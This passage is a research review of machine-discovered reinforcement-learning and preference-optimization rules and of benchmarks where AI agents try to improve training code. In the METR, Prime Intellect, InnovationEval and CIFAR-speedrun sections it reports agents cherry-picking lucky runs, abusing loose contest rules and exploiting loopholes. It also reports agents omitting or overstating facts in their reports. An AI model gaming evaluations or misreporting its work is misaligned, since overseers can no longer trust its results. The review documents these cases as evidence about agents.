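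Disco57's Atari results alone would be weak evidence that the rule works more generally, since it was discovered on those games. But it also beat the published methods on ProcGen, which was not in its meta-training. In the difficult dungeon game NetHack, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition without rewards or subtasks designed for the game. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to MuZero in the puzzle game Sokoban, neither of which was in its meta-training.

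According to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, the rule also works for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in meta-training, and it improves as the training environments become more numerous and varied. VeLO's advantage, by contrast, disappeared as models grew.

The predictions that emerged differ from an ordinary value function. They often rise sharply before a large reward, and they contain information about how random the agent's future choices will be. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value function do. When the researchers disturbed the later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed considerably, so the rule bootstraps from quantities that no person defined.

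People still designed much of DiscoRL. Besides its free predictions, the agent has a conventional estimate of the value of each action, with its own hand-designed target. People also chose the agent's architecture and how to measure the distance between outputs and targets. LPG had no conventional value function, so in this respect DiscoRL relies more on human ideas than its predecessor did.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that meta-training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores. With two cores per chip, that is about 61,000 chip-hours, roughly a fiftieth of VeLO's meta-training, though the chips may have differed. Finding the best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to about three normal training runs of 200 million steps each.

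### Disco103 in other researchers' hands

DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, so others have been able to test it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) studied how the rule works on small tasks. Disco103 keeps a memory across updates throughout an agent's training. In a game of catching a falling ball, agents learned to play well even when Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the rule still worked with large rewards but failed with those below the normal size. The memory apparently helps the rule adjust to the scale of the rewards, which people often have to do by hand.

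Disco103 had mixed results against older algorithms. In a version of the ball game that never restarts, it scored 0.94 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.77 for DQN. In a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. On a sparse-reward exploration problem, Disco103, DQN and A2C all became unreliable at the same difficulty.

One of Luo's tests shows how easily a comparison can mislead. Luo reversed the controls partway through training and measured how well agents did afterwards. Disco103 appeared to recover better than DQN, by 0.52 on the same scale, but DQN was learning from a larger store of past experience, most of which was now out of date. With stores of equal size, DQN was ahead by 0.09. When both agents also discarded their old experience at the switch, DQN's lead grew to 0.32.

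Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents to work with a partner that was also learning, a situation that Disco103's meta-training had not included. They compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after 131,000 steps, but Disco103 had overtaken it after a million. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 10.0 for Disco103 with unfamiliar partners. MAPPO's agents had settled into fixed routines and often got in a new partner's way.

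The Overcooked result is a good example of two learning rules producing different behavior. But the two systems also differed in network size and in how they stored experience, so the learned rule may not explain all of the difference in behavior.

### GREMLIN's random games

DiscoRL needed dozens of human-designed games. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried to replace them with random neural networks. In each game, one network determines how 32 numbers change in response to one of four actions. Half of the reward depends on matching the choices of a second random network, and the other half on how a third rates the resulting state. Gaspard selected 16 games from those in which a version of DQN beat simple strategies such as repeating one action.

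Meta-training took 616 GPU-hours and 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57 needed to reach its best version. On four random games that Gaspard had held back, agents trained with the new rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table gives their average scores (higher is better) on six games designed by people, after 4 million training steps.

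| Game | Rule before meta-training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The new rule did better than its untrained version in all six games, so random games can be used to improve a learning rule. But it did worse than DQN in all six and worse than Disco103 in five. The gains were also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than with the untrained rule.

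The results for Disco103 are perhaps more surprising, because it lost to DQN on four games despite its record on Atari. Unlike DeepMind's agents, these were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps instead of 200 million. DQN always played its best-rated action, while agents trained with the learned rules sampled actions from their policies. Even so, a rule that is better in general shouldn't need large networks and long runs to beat an algorithm from the 2010s. Disco103's advantage probably depends on conditions like those of its meta-training.

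### A loss for learning from preferences

After pretraining, labs adjust language models to give answers that people prefer. In one common method, the data consist of prompts with two answers each, of which a person has preferred one. Let ρ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. If the preferred answer has become e times as likely relative to the rejected one, ρ is 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), designed by people, scales this to x = βρ and minimizes

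log(1 + e^(−x))

This loss falls steadily as x rises. Many other functions of x would also reward the model for favoring the better answer. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4 search for them. GPT-4 wrote a loss as code, the researchers used it to train a model with 7 billion weights, and GPT-4 received the model's score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench before proposing the next loss. In a preliminary experiment on images, GPT-4 tried a known way of softening the standard loss, then a squared error, and then a combination of the two, which worked better than either.

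After about 100 losses, the researchers picked one that also did well on other tasks and called it DiscoPOP. It blends DPO's loss with an exponential:

(1 − s) log(1 + e^(−x)) + s e^(−x)

where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05)) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from negative to positive.

Training starts with x = 0 for every pair of answers, and there a small step that reduces the loss makes the preferred answer less likely. A pair trained on its own would settle in a local minimum at about x = −0.12. With the β of 0.05 that the search used, this makes the preferred answer about 11 times less likely, relative to the rejected one, than before training. In practice, updates from other pairs move most pairs past the nearby peak in the loss, after which reducing the loss makes the preferred answer more likely. But at β = 0.01, a model that was meant to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative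 ones, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the local minimum was the cause. At β = 2.5 and above, training collapsed.

| Test | DPO | Published DPO model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.89 | 7.81 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval, wins against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Summaries, wins against human ones | 88.3% | – | 87.6% |
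| Summaries, corrected for length | 82.8% | – | 81.9% |

The evidence that DiscoPOP improves on DPO is weak. On AlpacaEval, it scored two points higher than the researchers' own DPO model, but the standard error of each win rate is about one point. A DPO model that others had already published with the same recipe almost matches DiscoPOP once answer length is taken into account. DPO was slightly better at summaries. DiscoPOP did a little better on film reviews at moderate values of β, but that test used GPT-2, a small and old model. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a test that would strengthen the evidence.

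DiscoPOP's small lead on MT-Bench may partly reflect the search itself, because choosing among 100 losses by a noisy score favors those that scored well by chance. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP's search optimized the final task directly. The 2024 paper avoided this by using simulated robots to search for a loss, then applying that loss to language models.

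### A loss for sharing work between experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains dozens of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them. On its own, the router tends to send almost every token to the same few experts, so developers add a load-balancing loss to spread tokens across all of them. Too strong a loss is also harmful, because it can keep the experts from specializing.

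Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, improved this loss with an evolutionary program search of the same kind as AlphaEvolve. The search started from the global-batch loss, which people designed and which developers have used for some of the most popular open models. For a layer with N experts, that loss is

N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert. The sum can look healthy even if a few experts get almost no tokens. The search added a term that acts only on experts selected less often than a threshold of 0.064/N. The term becomes stronger when the router concentrates on few experts and disappears once every expert is above the threshold.

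At each of the search's 30 steps, the researchers trained a model with 556 million weights on 2 billion tokens. They then tested the new loss on a model with 2.7 billion weights trained on nearly 30 billion tokens, using three strengths for the load-balancing loss. The new loss gave better perplexity and average results on seven benchmarks than the old one at comparable levels of imbalance. Its advantage was largest at the highest strength.

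Testing on a larger model makes this result more convincing than DiscoPOP's, but the new term's small size is a reason for caution. With 64 experts, it always adds less than 0.01 to a load-balancing loss of about 1, and that loss has a weight of at most 0.1 in training. Even a small term may be enough to revive an expert that gets almost no tokens, since that expert receives little other training signal. But unless the advantage holds up in repeated runs, some of it could be chance. The search also kept the human formula and added a correction to it. Lange and colleagues found that in other tasks, too, the search tended to stay close to its starting program.

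### Would hand-designed rules catch up?

None of these rules speeds up execution. DQNReg and ShinkaEvolve's loss seem to make learning modestly more efficient, although no one has measured how much extra training the old losses would need to match them. DiscoPOP shows no clear gain. LPG and GREMLIN show that a machine can find a working rule, but both rules are worse overall than hand-designed ones.

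DiscoRL is the strongest candidate so far for a capability gain. It comes from a search over what the agent should predict, and it performs well in games that weren't part of its meta-training. It also improves with larger agents and more data. But a score after 200 million steps per game can't establish a capability gain, because hand-designed rules might reach the same score after a billion steps.

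The other results are mixed. In Luo and Li's navigation task, MAPPO led after the shorter training run but trailed after one eight times as long, as would be expected if the hand-designed rule were stalling. The difference was small, and two training lengths don't show whether it would keep growing. In Sokoban, MuZero does slightly better than Disco103. DQN's wins on small tasks also make it unlikely that Disco103 is better at learning in general. On current evidence, DiscoRL makes learning much more efficient in games like those used to discover it, and it may also improve capability there.

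A machine-found rule would matter most if it trained a leading language model. People designed the known reinforcement learning rules for such models. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces these rules from the classic REINFORCE algorithm through PPO to GRPO and its variants. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, according to *GVPO++* (2026). Labs that don't publish their training methods may use machine-found rules.

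GRPO also suggests that DiscoRL's strengths may be less useful for language models. It has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. DiscoRL's predictions are valuable in games, where an agent has to anticipate rewards many steps ahead. When a checker can grade each finished answer, comparing answers may provide most of the same benefit. Long tasks in which a language model takes many actions before any reward are more like games and would be a better place to try a rule like DiscoRL's.

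## What research agents change when asked to improve training

The searches that produced DiscoRL and DiscoPOP could change only the parts of a learning method that researchers let them change. By 2026, research agents could read a whole training program, edit any line and run the result. An agent told to improve such a program can speed up the code, adjust the settings or replace the learning method. Its choices are evidence of whether machines look for better learning methods when nobody tells them where to look.

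### Autoresearch and classical search

The simplest test of this kind is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent gets one script that trains a language model with about 50 million weights. The agent edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, checks the loss on held-out text and tries again. It can change the architecture and the optimizer as well as the settings.

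Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested whether this freedom helps. They gave the script's 14 settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, to classical search programs, which can adjust any list of numbers. TPE estimates which values good trials have in common. CMA-ES draws values from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best results. Each method had 24 hours on one GPU, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

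| Method | What it could change | Average best loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Original script | – | 0.991 |
| Random values | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

In this study, the agent with the smaller language model made edits that behaved like a search over settings, and it lost to both classical methods, CMA-ES and TPE. Chi and colleagues' summary describes the agent in general this way, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it beat CMA-ES on average and practically tied with TPE, because repeated searches differed by ten times as much as the agent's average differed from TPE's.

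Even a tie is a poor result for the code-editing agent, because it could have invented a new optimizer while TPE could only adjust 14 settings. The best method, which let Claude override about 30% of the proposals from CMA-ES, also adjusted only those 14 settings. The code-editing agent's changes brought no measurable gain over good settings. However, five-minute runs make this outcome more likely because they favor changes that help immediately.

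### A contest that people had already optimized

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. It leaves much less room for better settings than Karpathy's script did. It is also a natural place to look for new learning methods, because the Muon optimizer was first developed for it.

In July 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared what agents and people achieve in this contest for the same money. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labor, to cut the time by another 1%. METR then started agents from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but these agents had picked out lucky runs, and the gains vanished when METR ran their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

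METR expresses such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only on budgets smaller than this. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay people for roughly a 1.2% improvement. METR warns that the estimate of human costs is very uncertain and that its agents probably ran experiments wastefully. Because the agents worked alone, the results don't show how much they could help a human contestant.

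The contest is scored in seconds, so a faster kernel counts as much as a better optimizer. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a version scored in training steps instead, where faster code doesn't improve the score. To claim a record, an agent has to train its program eight times with random seeds it can't change, and the average loss has to beat the target by a small margin. The company added these rules after agents abused looser ones.

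### Ten repositories and one scale

AI4AI-Bench, which Chi and colleagues presented in August 2026, is the broadest test of whether agents change how a model learns. It consists of ten research repositories, each with a working method for improving a particular model. Eight of the methods involve training, and the other two average existing models or remove weights from a model.

An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to read the code, change it and test its ideas with a quick proxy score. The researchers evaluate only the edited code. They run it from scratch for up to 12 hours, score up to three of the saved models with a measure the agent could not use, and keep the best result. They put the original code through the same procedure, so any difference in score must come from the agent's edits or from chance.

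To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. If the original method reaches b, the best possible value is p, and the agent's version reaches a better value x, its score is

0.1 + 0.9 (x − b)/(p − b)

In one repository, the original method produced a model that followed 42.4% of a set of instructions correctly. The best submission raised this to 62.2%, which closed 34% of the gap to 100% and earned a score of 0.41. When the metric is perplexity, the scoring formula uses its logarithm.

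| What the repository does | Measure | Original | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model on programming problems | Problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Trains a model to play the puzzle game Sokoban | Boards solved | 17.0% | 100% |
| Trains a small model to imitate a larger one | Competition mathematics | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Trains a model to judge answers | Correct judgments | 74.9% | 77.1% |
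| Trains a chat model on preferences | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Trains an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 |
| Makes a model forget selected facts | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 |
| Trains a generator of molecules | Loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Averages 72 image models | Images classified correctly | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Removes 70% of a language model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |

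The best submissions improved results greatly on four tasks and only slightly on the other six. Since each is the best of up to 29 attempts, some of the small gains could be luck. The image score of 17.7 is also less impressive than it looks. Another neural network assigns the score, and such networks usually learn from human ratings out of 10, so the image generator probably learned to exploit the scoring network.

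Chi and colleagues tested six systems at different levels of reasoning effort, with 29 configurations and 290 attempts in total. The average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol was second at 0.191, and GPT-5.6 Luna was lowest at 0.117. In 124 attempts, the agent's version scored below the original method or failed to produce a usable model.

These averages look worse than they should, because nobody could reach 1 on several of the tasks. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. But the original methods are a modest standard. They are working research code, and Chi and colleagues do not claim that they are the best people can do.

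### How often the agents changed learning

A separate language model read the submitted code and sorted the changes into two groups. Some affect only how a run goes: its length and settings, which saved model to keep, and how many weights to train. Others affect how the model learns: its loss, training signal, update rule and data.

The language model found a change it could classify in 263 of the 280 submissions it read. Of these, 141 did not change the learning procedure, even though the instructions explicitly called for a better training algorithm. Of the same 263, 253 changed how long training ran or how often it saved the model, while only 87 changed the loss. The 122 submissions that changed learning averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that did not.

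Many of the successful changes used known methods. On the pruning task, the original code removes weights in a single pass, with no training afterward. One agent added two rounds of training in which the pruned model learns to imitate the unpruned one, and perplexity fell from 53.4 to about 13. Training after pruning is an old idea, and the agent's contribution was to realize that the task allowed it.

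For Sokoban, the repository used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Agents that reached a perfect score instead generated many boards, labeled every position with its best move and trained the model to copy those moves. This is far more efficient than waiting for rewards, but it works only when a program can already solve the problem.

The agent that averaged image models did its most inventive work on speeding up testing. It arranged the weights of all 72 models in the GPU's memory so that testing a mixture took 0.38 seconds instead of 190. It then compared five ways of choosing the mixture. The two best, a known step-by-step selection method and mixing weights learned by gradient descent, were almost equally good. Faster execution led to a better model only because the agent used it to search among methods.

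Chi and colleagues conclude that today's agents arrive at a competent standard setup rather than design a better one, and their examples support this. The resulting models are much better than the originals, and a researcher with an outdated training program would benefit from such an agent, but the learning methods are not new.

### Why the higher scores do not show cause

Chi and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show whether agents would score higher if they changed learning more often, because stronger systems changed learning more often. Those systems might have scored higher even if they had adjusted only the settings.

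Higher reasoning effort has a similar effect. From the lowest effort level to the highest, the share of submissions that changed learning rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. But agents at the highest level also ran more tests (among the GPT models, a median of 16, compared with 4 at the lowest level) and more often delivered code that worked. Of the 19 attempts that scored zero, 12 came from the two lowest levels. Some of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if no agent had changed the learning method.

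Scores also vary by task. On the pruning task, most submissions scored above 0.3, while on the programming task none scored above 0.111. If agents changed learning more often on tasks with more to gain, the averages would differ for that reason alone. Without Sokoban, the gap between the averages shrinks from 0.100 to 0.054.

Agents could also create part of the gap by discarding failed changes. If an agent tries a new loss, sees the proxy score fall and restores the old one, its final code shows no change to learning, so it counts among the 141. An agent whose new loss worked would keep it and count among the 122. Successful ideas would therefore be overrepresented in the 122.

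The difference holds within four of the five models that Chi and colleagues compared, so differences in strength between models can't fully explain it. To measure the effect directly, researchers could give the same model the same tasks and decide at random whether it may change the learning procedure.

### Trying to match a human discovery

The task in AI4AI-Bench is to improve existing code, and known methods are enough for that. InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether agents can come up with a method they have not seen. The standard is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method from a recent paper, in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

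Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper. Each was asked to develop a training method that beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count, apparently by using earlier methods available to it, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, Sol's figure fell to 15%. Under the sorting questions in the first section, this counts as at most a small gain in learning efficiency.

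The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the scores, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both reports also described their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents meant to cheat or were confused. Either way, a person has to check the work, which offsets some of the time agents save. In June, METR (2026) had already detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

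The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of SDPO. Astra searched the code for the method's name, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but didn't mention in its report where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several experiments failed. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one.

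InnovationEval has covered only one discovery so far, SDPO, which is a hard standard to match. It was published because it worked, and most ideas that researchers try do not. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might well fail too, and Owen and Bye's summary reports no such attempt. The result shows that these agents can't reliably produce a method of this quality, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

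Agents have outperformed people on the narrower problem of reducing faults such as deception and flattery in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods and data for this purpose. Its best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, although each researcher had at most eight hours, which is a short time to develop a training method. Claude's methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Faster execution can't explain these results, because the methods change what a model learns. But they correct specific faults that benchmarks can measure and aren't meant to make learning more efficient in general.

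### More experiments at OpenAI

A company can benefit greatly from agents that never invent a learning method, because researchers spend much of their time carrying out other people's ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using over $600 of agent computation a day.

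OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days measures how long the agents ran. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as research output, but an agent can run without producing anything useful.

Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

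OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures. Amdahl's law, which also limits the value of a faster kernel, explains why. If a researcher spends half their time choosing ideas and interpreting results, agents that do everything else instantly can at most double the researcher's output. Computing power also limits progress, because an agent can write an experiment in minutes but can't make its training run much shorter.

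A lab that tests twice as many ideas of the same quality should still find roughly twice as many good ones, and some of these will be better learning methods. AI would then have sped up the search for learning methods without inventing any of them. OpenAI's account is good evidence of this kind of help, but it includes no example of an agent discovering an optimizer, loss or architecture.

### Training a model to choose experiments

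Deciding what to try is the part of research that OpenAI's agents do least, and researchers have begun to train language models to do it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to the architecture, loss or optimizer of other language models. A separate agent turned each proposal into code.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal, and the true reward is how much the proposal improves a finished training run. Lin and colleagues estimated that testing 25,600 proposals, each on a model with 486 million weights, would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. They therefore used GPT-6 Sol to predict how well each proposal would work, based on the results of 100 real experiments.

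A model that trains on predicted rewards tends to drift towards proposals that the predictor overrates. For example, GPT-6 Sol favored a batch size change that usually made NanoChat, a small open language model, worse. Without further experiments, the share of NanoChat proposals containing this change rose from about 30% to 79%. Lin and colleagues prevented this by pausing three times to test highly rated proposals in real training runs and give the results to the predictor. The share then fell to 8%. The whole process took 200 real runs and cost about $56,000.

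On new combinations of model and training budget, the trained model's proposals lowered the loss of ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model without this training, lowered it by 0.0065. The trained model's average improvement was 1.28% of the loss, equivalent to using roughly 30% more compute on the first section's loss curve with an exponent of 0.05.

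About four fifths of that gain came from one family, Qwen3, for which every method found large improvements. Without Qwen3, the trained model's average gain was 0.0044, or about 8% of compute by the same curve, compared with 0.0031 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, the trained model's proposals made the loss slightly worse on average, and no method found an improvement clearly larger than random variation, probably because NanoChat's training recipe left little to improve.

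The model learned to propose a Muon-like optimizer, one of its most successful ideas, in 78% of its proposals for the OLMo-3 family, up from 7%. The optimizer nearly always helped on OLMo-3 and Qwen3, but it made results worse on NanoChat, and the model stopped proposing it there. Karpathy's autoresearch script, which trains a version of NanoChat, already uses Muon, so the recommendation may have been redundant.

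The model had learned where a human invention is useful. Lin and colleagues built this limit into the task by having proposals draw on a library of known changes, 40 of them for ordinary language models. A proposal can combine these changes, choose numerical values and vary some of the options. Knowing which existing idea fits a new case is valuable, since much of research consists of it. The skill also carried over to Qwen3 models when the researchers left that family out of the training. But the test models had only 115 to 486 million weights, and the researchers compared proposals at a single size at a time, so the results don't show whether any change makes the loss curve steeper.

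### Stronger models and unpublished work

These results may already understate what agents can do, because agents are improving quickly. The autoresearch comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, and InnovationEval's fair test used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models in METR's contest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the newest in AI4AI-Bench were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these four studies of training methods includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which were available by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report that tests both on the group's own tasks.

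A single generation of models can make a difference. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Fable 5 could. Like the NanoGPT speedrun, this contest rewards faster code as well as better learning, and according to the title, Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the task. Performance rose much more steeply on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, but the gains were mainly in execution.

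Newer models are also harder to test fairly because their training data includes more recent papers. For each generation, Epoch AI will need a new discovery from a paper published after the model's training data ends. Most tests so far are also limited to small models or short runs. OpenRSI, an early-stage research project, plans tests with up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per run. In one, agents would try to improve the pretraining of models with between 550 million and 2.5 billion weights, a range that might reveal a steeper loss curve.

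Public tests also can't rule out discoveries inside companies. The leading labs have the most computing power and the strongest agents, and a lab that secretly had a learning method better than Muon at full scale would have a large advantage.
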